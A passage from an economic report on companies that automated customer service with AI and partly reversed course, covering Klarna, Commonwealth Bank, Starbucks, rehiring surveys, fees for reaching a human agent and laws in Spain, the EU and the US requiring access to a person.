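In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had led to "lower quality" at Klarna, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. News outlets reported a reversal, but Klarna had two new agents at that point, as Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Both were freelancers in a pilot that let them choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left other roles, and a spokesperson called the company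 "very much still AI-first".

Two agents were a tiny part of Klarna's customer service. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop in August 2025, Siemiatkowski said the AI agent was handling 1.3 million contacts a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. If that was still two-thirds of the total, the other third would take about 400 people at the same pace, and more if those contacts were harder. So Klarna probably had hundreds of people answering customers both before and after its supposed reversal. Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong, and that Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations it had previously outsourced while giving more work to the AI.

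It isn't clear what went wrong with quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained about generic answers and an AI agent that couldn't handle complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's chatbot in 2024 and found it accurate but limited. It repeated the help documents and quickly passed him to a person. Yet Klarna told investors in early 2025 that satisfaction had not dropped since the launch, and in November that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with people.

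Both accounts could be true. The AI may have handled simple questions well, while customers with complicated ones had to get past it to reach a person. Klarna may also have had investors in mind, because it listed its shares in New York in September 2025, and a company about to go public has good reason to advertise its savings. Leggett made a similar point about the timing.

Klarna has saved money by using AI, but less than its claims suggest. In November 2025 it said the AI was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million in total. But customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of that year, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna had 32% more active customers by then, so the quarterly cost per customer fell by 10%, from about 49 cents to about 44 cents. The $60 million is therefore measured against what Klarna thinks it would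 have spent without the AI.

Siemiatkowski described Klarna's longer-term plan in a February 2026 podcast interview. He compared AI service to factory-made furniture, which is cheap enough for everyone and has made people appreciate an artisan's work. Customer Experience Dive reported him as saying that AI would likewise give everyone cheap service, while people would provide the "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some of its keenest customers to work for it part-time from home. The interviewer, Harry Stebbings, objected that human agents are often unprepared for VIP service. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Siemiatkowski's reply that these recruits know the product and understand how customers feel. He described their satisfaction scores as "through the roof", which is hard to interpret without knowing which customers they served.

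Klarna seems to present human service as a better product, but it has no human-service tier in the usual sense, because Siemiatkowski described no surcharge and promised a person to everyone who wants one. Klarna would have to recover the cost through customer loyalty. Siemiatkowski had already given this brand reason in 2025, when he said that "from a brand perspective" customers must know a person is available (quoted in Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*). Part-time workers who log on when they like may also spare Klarna some of the scheduling costs that can make a small human team unprofitable.

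Klarna is still automating. It expects its workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, without layoffs (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026 it gave a small group of users an AI assistant that helps with shopping, returns and bookings (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026).

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, reversed a much smaller cut within weeks. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its inquiry line. The Cootamundra Herald reported that the bank was cutting 90 jobs in all, including those 45. The bank said automating simple queries made it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

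Commonwealth Bank said its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank had to offer overtime and tell team leaders to answer the phones. In August the union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the workers. The workers could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave, HRD reported in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The union called the reversal a major win and credited weeks of pressure from staff, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

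Even if the bot worked exactly as the bank said, it may not have replaced 45 people. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the bank's 2,000 calls. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls would take about nine people. The bank may have expected the number of calls to keep falling.

Some later accounts blamed the software. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* says the bank found its AI systems "unable to cope". The bank itself blamed its own assessment of the jobs. The press reported that the bank had restored the jobs but not that it had withdrawn the bot, so it appears to have kept both.

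### Drive-through ordering at McDonald's

McDonald's tried AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years and ended the trial in 2024. Ivanova recounts some of the AI's mistakes, such as trying to add bacon to an ice cream and giving one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

Taking a drive-through order is quick and simple, but a mistake is expensive. The kitchen may have to make the order again while every car behind waits, which can easily cost more than the few seconds of labour the software saved. McDonald's therefore had a good reason to go back to people even if its customers didn't care who took their order.

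The trial is also weak evidence about what AI can do now. It began before ChatGPT existed, so, like the case of the Chinese lender's AI debt collectors, it mostly shows how an older generation of software performed.

### Salesforce and Lunar did not go back

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, made a far larger cut than Commonwealth Bank. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of its own AI agents. The AI and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that satisfaction scores were "nearly identical".

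The 44% cut to Salesforce's team is consistent with the AI taking half of the conversations. The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret because the AI may have had the easier questions. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, so reporting a large, trouble-free cut helps it advertise them.

Later news reports don't show a reversal at Salesforce. In March, the Washington Times (2026) listed it among companies that had added an undisclosed number of workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI services. Those roles could include a few former support jobs, but that is far short of restoring 4,000. In August 2026, Salesforce filed notice of another 133 job cuts, this time mostly in engineering, according to AlgeriaTech (2026).

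Lunar, an online bank, also reports that automation worked. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, told the Swedish news site Realtid that 80% of customer sessions end without being passed to a person (Andersen, 2026, *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). Of those sessions, 70% get the top satisfaction score in the bank's own ratings, a higher share than when people answered everything.

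That comparison favours the AI because its ratings leave out the 20% of sessions it passed on. The 80% is also only a containment rate, so it doesn't show how many customers had their problems solved. Still, Lunar had a year or more of other firms' mistakes to learn from, and it saw no reason to go back.

Klarna arguably belongs with these two firms. It added a little human service but still sends most customers to AI, and it has never returned to human agents the work that the chatbot took over in 2024.

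### How common are reversals?

The Washington Times found no reliable national figure for US workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later got them back, because firms usually mix AI-related layoffs into broader restructuring. Seven months later, in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, Bussewitz (2026) of the Associated Press still described the frequency of such reversals as hard to know. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms don't always announce them, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts.

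Firms that automate without trouble also make few headlines, so news reports show that reversals happen but not whether they are typical. For figures, journalists rely mostly on the staffing firm Robert Half, the workforce development firm Careerminds, the workforce-data company Visier, and Gartner. Their figures range from about 5% to 68%, mainly because the firms count different things.

| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as a reversal | Result |
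|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US | Hiring managers (accounts differ on which ones) | Rehiring for the same or a similar role after cutting one because of AI | 32% |
| Robert Half, Canada | Hiring managers who had cut positions after adopting AI | Adding back the same or very similar roles | 34% |
| Careerminds | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs | Refilling at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
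| Visier | Employees whom their employer had dismissed, for any reason | The same person returning to the same employer | 5.3% |
| Gartner | Companies that blamed AI for job cuts | Rehiring for similar work under other job titles | 50% by 2027 (forecast) |

The 32% is the most quoted of these figures, but sources disagree about which group it is a share of. Robert Half supplied it to CNBC, according to TechSpot. EMARKETER reports that 32% of all US hiring managers had cut a role mainly because of AI and then rehired for it. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) gives the share as just under a third of only those US and Canadian managers who had cut such a role. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers but doesn't settle the question.

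Among 1,000 hiring managers, 320 would have reversed a cut if the figure covers all of them. If it covers only those who cut a role, and 200 did, the number would be 64.

The smaller number is more believable. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* clearly presents Robert Half's Canadian result as a share of managers who had eliminated positions. It also cites a 2025 survey by the software firm Orgvue in which 39% of business leaders had cut jobs because of AI. If a similar share of US managers had cut jobs, and 32% of all managers had both cut and rehired, about four in five of those who cut would have rehired, which is more than even Careerminds found.

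Even the narrower figure would count a manager who eliminated 50 roles and refilled one. Robert Half surveys managers in finance, technology, marketing, law and human resources as well as customer support, so most of the reversals are outside customer service. Such surveys include cases like that of the carmaker Ford, which hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality checks disappointed it. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives rates by field from an earlier Robert Half report, in which 29% had rehired overall. Finance was highest at 44%, and customer support was below technology's 32%.

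Robert Half says an independent research firm carries out the fieldwork. But Robert Half earns its money by finding staff for employers, so it benefits from reports that employers need staff after all.

Careerminds got its much higher figure by surveying 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Of the organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half (Tilo, 2026). About half of the HR leaders said they had rehired within six months.

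Such quick rehiring raises doubts about whether AI caused the layoffs. A firm that cuts staff when business is slow can blame AI, which sounds better to investors than falling sales, and hire again when business picks up. This would appear in a survey as an AI reversal even though AI had little to do with either decision. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) quotes Andrea Derler of Visier calling AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". Gartner likewise says that broader economic conditions influenced most recent cuts in customer service.

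Visier's figure comes from the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, so it doesn't depend on what managers remember or are willing to admit. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* reports that 5.3% of dismissed employees returned to their old employer, and that the rate had been rising. But the figure covers layoffs for every reason, and it leaves out cases where a firm fills an old role with a new person. It would include Klarna's freelancers only if they had worked there before. It therefore doesn't measure what share of AI-related cuts firms reverse.

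Gartner's 50% is a forecast, and it is hard to check because it concerns people who return under different job titles. It also applies only to firms that cut agents because of AI, which 20% of the 321 customer service leaders in Gartner's October 2025 survey had done. If that share held and half of those firms rehired, about 10% of customer service operations would have reversed a cut. Most of the others told Gartner they were serving more customers with steady staffing, so they had no cuts to reverse.

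Rehiring may not bring back the old service. Forrester predicted that firms would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs attributed to AI, but that most would move the work offshore to cheaper workers, TechSpot reports. A firm that replaces its agents with a chatbot and then with cheaper agents abroad has restored human service, but is hardly selling it as a premium.

### What made firms go back

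McDonald's changed course because its AI failed, and Klarna did so at least partly for the same reason, which is the backstop reason for keeping people. Both firms started with software that is now years out of date. In most of the surveys that list reasons, managers also cite work that AI could not yet do. Among Canadian managers who restored roles, 38% said that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected, and 36% said that it couldn't replace institutional knowledge.

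Overload explains more of the reversals than the headlines suggest. Commonwealth Bank's staff were working overtime because calls kept coming, whether or not the bot answered its share correctly. In the Canadian survey, 38% of managers cited growing demand, the same share that cited the need for oversight, and a third mentioned burnout or strain among the remaining staff. Managers could evidently give several reasons. These firms had counted on AI to free more time than it did, or had more work than they expected. They would have needed more capacity even if customers didn't care whether a person or a machine served them, and better software could provide it.

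Commonwealth Bank also faced a union that could challenge its numbers before a tribunal. Without that challenge, the bank might not have noticed its mistake, and would probably have taken longer than a few weeks if it had. Bad publicity can have a similar effect, and may have led Hewlett-Packard to drop its enforced phone waits days after introducing them. Such pressure protects jobs where workers are organised or journalists are interested, regardless of what customers would pay.

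The remaining reason for reversing is that human service can be a selling point. Among the reversals above, only Klarna's fits, and only in part. The nearest parallel elsewhere is the coffee chain Starbucks, which decided in 2025 to put more baristas in its cafés. The surveys add little evidence. In the Canadian one, 37% of managers who restored roles said the jobs involved managing relationships that AI couldn't replicate. Some of those relationships may matter because clients like dealing with a person, but the managers came from fields like law and accounting as well as customer support, and a relationship can also matter because the adviser knows the client's affairs.

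Klarna presents human service as a selling point, but it may be keeping people mainly as a backup for its AI. If customers are as satisfied with the AI as with people, as Klarna claims, its decision to keep offering people suggests that it sees some value in human contact itself. But its people now get the more demanding conversations, which the AI may still handle badly, and a company that only wanted a backup would assign the work the same way. Klarna could test whether human service is a selling point by letting some customers with simple questions go straight to a person, then checking whether they shop with it more often than similar customers who got the AI.

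## Who already sells human service, and at what price?

Starbucks put more people back in its cafés and publishes results every quarter, so it is the best place to look for a return on human service. It charges nothing extra for a barista's attention, so any gain has to come from customers visiting more often or spending more per visit. Phone companies, airlines, software firms and banks charge more openly for access to a person, or reserve it for their best customers, but they disclose much less about the returns.

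### What Starbucks automated and what it restored

In 2022 Starbucks began installing the Siren System, machines meant to speed up preparing food and drinks. Brian Niccol, who became chief executive in September 2024, halted the rollout the following spring. He told analysts that Starbucks had been "removing labour from the stores" in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that this assumption had proved wrong (Wealth Professional's *Starbucks pulls back automation plan as sales fall and margins shrink*).

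Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with this episode, as a sign that hospitality is part of what a coffee chain sells. But the episode was a poor test of automation. A spokesperson said the Siren System was in less than 10% of the company's own US stores, according to CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas*, so Starbucks had cut staff in many stores without the machines. Service there would have suffered even if customers didn't care who made their coffee. The machines also replaced work behind the counter, while a barista still served the customer.

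Starbucks tested adding staff in 700 stores, along with a new way of assigning them to tasks. In the transcript in MarketBeat's *Starbucks Q2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), Niccol says that the pilot improved speed and increased transactions, and that spending on labour worked better than spending on equipment. He gives no sales figure. The most precise result came from stores testing an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make drinks, where the average café wait fell by two minutes.

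The company combined the two in a programme called Green Apron Service. It started with 2,000 stores in May 2025 and went nationwide that August, after an eight-week pilot in 1,500 stores, according to Starbucks' *Elevating Every Visit* (2025). Baristas also began writing notes on cups, and the company brought back ceramic mugs, free refills and comfortable seats.

### What the extra staff cost

Starbucks has invested more than $500 million in its café staff since its turnaround began, according to its chief operating officer, Grams (2026), in *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off*. Fortune (2026) reports that the money went on extra staff at busy hours, training and store upgrades. Baristas cost about $30 an hour in pay and benefits, so $500 million would pay for about 17 million hours of their time, or four and a half hours a day for a year in each of roughly 10,000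 US stores.

Starbucks' costs rose well before its sales did. In the year to September 2025, the cost of running its own stores rose from 51.4% of their revenue to 55.5%, according to the company's *Company Delivers Global Comparable Store Sales Growth* (2025). At the old ratio, those costs would have been about $1.3 billion lower. Inflation and weak sales explain part of the increase.

The table shows the results in North America. Comparable sales cover only stores open for at least 13 months, and the changes are from a year earlier.

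| Quarter ending | Comparable sales | Transactions | Average spend per transaction | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | −6% | −10% | +4% | 18.7% |
| June 2025 | −2% | −3% | +1% | 13.3% |
| September 2025 | 0% | −1% | +1% | 4.5% |
| March 2026 | +7.1% | +4.4% | +2.6% | 9.9% |
| June 2026 | +8.1% | +4.2% (US only) | +3.6% (US only) | 13.6% |
| September 2026 | +7.9% | +2.7% | +5% | 12.3% |

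Sales recovered strongly, but profit took longer. In the quarter ending March 2026, North American operating income fell from $748 million to $680 million although revenue rose 7%, and Starbucks (2026) listed labour investments first among the causes. The region's margin rose in the next quarter for the first time in more than two years, Niccol says in FactSet's *Starbucks Corp. (SBUX) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). *Story Stocks*, a market commentary, attributes part of that improvement to tariff refunds.

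Starbucks's recovery in the latest quarter was smaller than headlines suggest. Net income rose 409%, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026), but a year earlier Starbucks had taken a $755 million charge, mostly for closing stores. Without one-time items, it earned 80 cents a share, according to Durbin's *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (2026). It earned the same amount in that quarter of 2024.

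Compounding the September figures gives a similar result. The average comparable store now takes in about 1% more money than in 2023, from roughly 8% fewer transactions, each about 10% larger. These figures are approximate because the set of stores changes every year. The turnaround has reversed the fall in sales, but many of the lost visits have not come back.

Whether the staffing has paid for itself depends on how much of the growth it caused. If the $500 million were a yearly cost and Starbucks kept 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after ingredients and other costs, it would need $1 billion in extra sales a year to break even, or about 3.6% of North American revenue. Comparable sales there grew 6.6% in the year to September 2026, so the extra staff would have to account for a little over half of that growth.

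### What brought customers back

Starbucks made many other changes at the same time. It cut its menu by 30% and gave baristas an AI assistant to help them fix equipment and learn recipes, according to Fortune (2026). By the middle of 2026 it had also refurbished more than 1,000 cafés, launched popular new drinks, expanded delivery and raised the share of food items in stock to nearly 99%. Niccol says the refurbishments themselves increased transactions.

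Store closures probably helped too. Starbucks closed 627 stores in September 2025, over 90% of them in North America, and another 250 in North America a year later. A closed store drops out of the comparable-sales figures. Some of its customers presumably move to another Starbucks nearby, which records higher sales without improving its service.

Even the growth that staffing did cause may have little to do with a taste for human company. More baristas make a queue move faster. Starbucks reports that about 80% of its own US stores now deliver café orders within four minutes. More than 1,000 unionised baristas went on strike in November 2025, partly to demand more staff to shorten customers' waits. Roughly half of customers use the drive-through, where they see a barista only briefly.

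The company reports that customers feel more connected to its staff, but it hasn't published the measure in a form outsiders can check. It could separate the effect of speed from the effect of human contact by comparing two groups of stores with equally short waits, one with baristas who have time to talk and one without.

Prices give little support to the idea of a premium either. In the quarter ending June 2026, price increases contributed less than one percentage point of the growth in average spending at Starbucks. Most of the rest came from delivery, food and customised drinks. If customers are paying for the baristas, they do so mainly by coming back, which is the brand reason for keeping human staff.

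Automation has also continued out of customers' sight. Cansler (2026) reports in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* that in the coming year Starbucks will test AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders while they talk to customers. McDonald's had its AI take the order itself, but Starbucks is keeping a person in the conversation, so it can save labour without customers noticing.

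### Fees for using a person

By 2021, the American phone company Verizon was charging customers $7 to pay a bill through a human agent, though they could pay for free by themselves. The fee applied only to tasks that Verizon considered simple enough for customers to do alone. Lahey (2021), in *Would you pay for customer service from a human?*, learned of it from Verizon's automated phone system.

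Verizon's $7 fee covers nearly 20 minutes of work at the median wage of an American customer service representative, so the company may well have made money on each of these calls. But it told one angry customer that its goal was "for no one to pay this fee". Verizon was using the fee to reduce calls, whereas a company selling human service as a premium would want more buyers.

People who pay such a fee may want to get something done rather than to have company. Lahey wanted to postpone a payment and had tried the automated system once before, but it hadn't recorded the change. Other payers may be older people who don't use the internet. A writer at Gizmodo estimated that if 1.6 million such customers each paid $6.60 a month, the big carriers would collect about $126 million a year. Verizon alone had revenue of $130 billion in 2018.

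Customers who pay may also lack a better alternative. Lahey observes that most companies with such fees are in industries where switching providers is hard. Around 2002, the phone company Sprint let customers choose between an automated agent called Claire and a human agent for an extra fee. Customers intensely disliked Claire. Years later, when the other big carriers charged for payments made through a human agent, Sprint did not.

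Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, charged passengers to have an agent print their boarding pass, but for tax reasons it sold tickets more cheaply at the airport counter than online. Neither price was based on how much passengers value dealing with a person.

### Free access that brings in sales

A study at a credit union provides better evidence that human contact can pay. Michelle Shell and Ryan Buell of Harvard Business School studied what happens when companies send anxious customers to self-service. Lahey reports that customers were more likely to go ahead with an approved loan if the credit union invited them to speak to a loan officer. The researchers had no evidence that these customers cost more to serve.

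Shell told Lahey that easy access to a person reduced customers' anxiety even though very few of them used it. This is consistent with customers wanting access more than a conversation. A firm that offers calls for free may therefore gain from every customer the offer reassures, whereas charging per call brings in money only from the few who call.

Suppose a lender invites 1,000 approved borrowers to talk to a loan officer. Fifty of them call, costing the lender $10 each, and the invitation leads 20 more people to take the loan, each worth $500 in profit. The lender spends $500 and earns $10,000. A $7 fee per call would bring in at most $350 and might lose some of the 20. These figures are invented, and Lahey's article doesn't give the size of the real effect. Shell suspected that firms harm themselves by charging anxious customers to talk to a person, but said this had yet to be studied.

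The credit union's customers were making a large decision, and the invitation may have worked partly by reminding them to finish the application, which a text message could also do. AI could probably answer many of their questions too, so the loan officer's lasting value depends on whether customers find software equally reassuring.

### Paid support plans and priority lines

Customers pay directly for access to experts most often in business software. Amazon's cloud computing division, for example, long charged at least $100 a month for a support plan that let customers phone an engineer at any hour. The price rose with the customer's spending.

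These support plans include faster replies, more expertise and help with a customer's particular system. A company whose website is down will pay whoever can restore it soonest, so a plan's price is very weak evidence of how much customers value human contact. Better software also threatens this kind of revenue most. A vendor could keep selling the plan with AI agents answering most of the questions, and many buyers would be happy as long as their systems came back up.

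Priority lines work differently, because customers qualify for them by being valuable to the firm. Airlines give frequent flyers a separate number with shorter waits, and banks assign wealthy clients a named adviser. These customers could afford to pay, but the firm has good reason not to charge them. In the earlier bank example, keeping customers worth $300 each in future profit covered half the cost of human service. If each were worth $3,000, the bank would save $120 a year per customer at a cost of $24, so it should offer the service for free.

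So a firm can keep human agents for its most profitable customers even if no customer would pay extra to reach one. The same calculation explains why it might give everyone else an AI agent. But a human priority line makes sense only if people retain those customers better than software does. A named adviser who knows the family probably does, at least for now. An airline's priority line mostly offers a shorter wait, and AI agents can answer without any wait.

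Some firms mix the two approaches by charging customers to join the valued group. A premium credit card may come with a dedicated phone line, but its annual fee also pays for airport lounges, insurance and travel credits, so nobody can tell from the fee how much cardholders pay for the human service.

### Promises of a real or local person

Before AI agents, companies promised customers call centres in their own country. In 2003, after complaints, the computer maker Dell stopped sending business customers' support calls to India, but households' calls still went there. In 2008 it began selling support from North America to households for $12.95 a month.

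Dell gave its large customers domestic service because of what they spent, while households had to buy it. Dell could charge for a domestic agent only because many customers considered the standard service worse. Their complaints were largely about being understood and getting the problem fixed, which again suggests that they wanted domestic agents for better results rather than for their own sake. Dell must have expected some households to pay the monthly price, but the price doesn't show how many did.

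Other companies used domestic customer service to win back customers and did not charge extra for it. Santander's UK bank moved its call centres back from India in 2011, and the phone company BT finished bringing its consumer calls back to the UK and Ireland in 2020. Once several rivals have done this, domestic service no longer sets any of them apart.

A promise of human service can also end for reasons unrelated to customers. Discover, an American credit card company, advertised for years that its agents were all in the United States, and its 2024 Super Bowl advertisement promised that customers could speak to a human. Capital One bought Discover in 2025 and can cut those agents to save money. A customer who chose the card for its rewards may not notice for months.

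The advertisements do show that marketing departments believed the promise would attract people. The promise costs the firm little if few customers call, and it may reassure those who don't, as the credit union's invitation did. But an advertisement's effect on sales is hard to separate from the effect of the card's other benefits, and the company has no reason to publish a disappointing result.

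AI particularly weakens the appeal of domestic call centres. A voice agent can speak with any accent, answer at once and cost less than an offshore call centre, so it removes much of what customers disliked about their calls going abroad. Firms that advertised local agents as easier to understand can still advertise a person, but only to customers who want one for some other reason.

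## Where does the law require a person?

A firm can drop its own promise to provide a human agent, as Capital One can with Discover's, but it cannot drop a legal duty to provide one. As of early December 2026, Spain has the broadest such duty, the EU has a narrower one for financial contracts, and the main federal measures in the United States are still proposals.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | What customers can demand | How fast | Penalty |
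|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | In force, but firms have until 28 December to comply | Firms in essential services, and other large consumer firms | A person, at any point in a call or chat | 95% of requests in under three minutes, on average | Fines under the general consumer code |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | In application since 19 June | Firms selling financial services to consumers at a distance | A person instead of a chatbot before signing, and sometimes afterwards | In business hours | Each country decides |
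| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill in committee | Firms that deal with US consumers | A person in the US instead of an AI or an agent abroad | "Immediately" | Same as for unfair or deceptive practices |
| US rules on offshore call centres | Proposal | Phone, cable and satellite TV companies | A US call centre instead of a foreign one | As fast as for callers who reach it directly | No specific fine |

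### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) requires the companies it covers to let anyone who contacts them by phone or online ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point. That person must reply in real time. A customer who is unhappy with the reply can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same call or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, get back to the customer the same working day. For these companies, the simulated bank's rule of refusing a transfer until the fourth request would be illegal, as would Hewlett-Packard's 15-minute holds.

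Suppliers of water, energy, passenger transport and post must comply whatever their size. Phone companies and financial firms must too, though the laws for their own sectors take priority. Any other company that sells mainly to consumers in Spain must comply if it has at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The location of the company or its call centre makes no difference.

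The cost can be considerable for small suppliers. A water company must take reports of supply failures at any hour, and customers can always ask for a person. Together, these duties seem to require someone to be available all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four full-time workers even if few customers call.

Companies must measure their service every year, hire an accredited auditor to check the figures and publish the results. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it followed the law. The audit and penalty rules do not apply to financial firms, which answer to their own regulators.

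The law also requires customer service to be free and forbids companies to earn any income from it, directly or indirectly, at customers' expense. Verizon's $7 charge for paying a bill through an agent would clearly break this rule. A more expensive tier with quicker human help might break it too, because a court could treat the higher price as indirect income. The law protects only consumers, so a software company could still sell support to businesses.

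Companies had twelve months to adapt, ending on 28 December 2026 according to the certification company Kiwa in *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, so there is no evidence yet of how the law affects prices or staffing.

### A person before signing a financial contract

The EU's rule applies when a consumer takes out a loan, an insurance policy or another financial service at a distance, for example online. Member states had to pass national laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland's version gives customers the right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *New Rights for Financial Services Consumers Introduced*.

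The seller must explain the contract free of charge. If it does so through a chatbot or another automated tool, the customer can ask for a person. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, help from a person should also be free and available during business hours (Council of the EU (2023)). After signing, customers have this right only "in justified cases" and if it doesn't unduly burden the firm. The recitals' examples of justified cases are contract renewals and major difficulties.

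This does little to help the customer disputing an $80 card charge. For a continuing contract such as a bank account, the directive's rules generally apply to the initial agreement, not to each later transaction. The customer would have to argue that the dispute is a justified case, and might still wait a long time for an answer.

EU consumers have no general right to human contact when a company uses a chatbot, although a chatbot can't be the company's only contact channel, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. The European Commission noted this gap in a review of consumer law and could address it in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on manipulative design and other online practices. Its 2025 consultation listed customer service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*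 (2025). But Inside Privacy found it unclear whether the Commission would propose a right to human contact.

The Commission first planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, expected it by the end of that year. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups* that business groups have asked the Commission to pause the project, while consumer advocates want new duties for companies. Once the proposal is published, the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text, so any right to a person under this act is probably years away.

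### American proposals against offshore call centres

Two senators introduced a bill in July 2025 that would go further than Spain's law in some respects. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require a business using AI for customer service to disclose this at the start of each contact and, on request, to transfer the customer immediately to a person in the United States. The bill sets no minimum business size and makes no exception for nights or weekends, so a small online shop with a chatbot would apparently need someone in the United States on call at all times.

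The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this duty as it enforces its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. A separate penalty of up to $10,000 a day would apply to employers with at least 50 call-centre workers that fail to give the government 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad. Employers of that size that moved the work would go on a public list for up to five years and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. A listed company that already had a grant would pay back 8.3% of it each month, or nearly all of it in a year.

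A company that replaced its American call centre with software would not go on the list, because it would not have moved work abroad. It would only need enough staff in the United States to serve customers who asked for a person. The last recorded action on the Senate bill is its referral to a committee on the day senators introduced it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, made its own proposal in March 2026 to cap the share of customer service calls that these companies handle abroad, and asked whether 30% would be a suitable limit (FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026)). Agents abroad would have to say at the start of a call that they are outside the country, and transfer the customer to a US call centre on request. Companies would have to handle passwords, social security numbers and card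 details in the United States. Comments closed in June, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The FCC's proposal is about where agents work, so it may encourage automation. Suppose a phone company's American staff answer 40 of every 100 calls and its foreign staff answer 60. To meet a 30% cap, the company could move 30 calls to the United States. It could also give an AI agent 43 of the calls its foreign staff answer, without hiring anyone in the United States. Foreign staff would then answer 17 of the 57 calls that people still handle, just under 30%. If the FCC counted automated calls in the total, the company would need to automate only 30.

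### Air Canada's chatbot

The Air Canada ruling adds to the cost of AI service but, unlike these rules, doesn't require a person. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and later argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said.

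In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect a passenger to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812 (roughly US$600), including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the award gives some idea of what an AI agent's mistake can cost a company. A human chat cost $3.34 more than an AI chat in Tannenbaum's sales trial, so one such award cancels the savings on about 180 chats. Few AI agents are likely to lose a case that often, because most customers won't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Companies are also liable for their employees' mistakes, so only the AI agent's additional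 errors count in favour of keeping people. Liability could matter more for a mortgage or an insurance claim, where one wrong answer can cost a customer thousands.

### What is left to sell

If every airline has to put callers through to a person, an airline can no longer stand out by doing so. Discover's promise that customers could speak to a human would likewise attract few people if every card issuer had to offer the same. In Shaked and Sutton's model, the better firm earns less as its rival's quality approaches its own, and a legal minimum forces the rival to improve.

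Firms can still compete on the quality of their human service. One airline might answer in 20 seconds while others take nearly three minutes, or let its staff rebook a stranded passenger without asking a manager. The audits that Spanish companies must publish could help that airline, because customers could compare waiting times before buying. The FCC also wants the labels on internet plans to show the share of calls that representatives in the United States handle.

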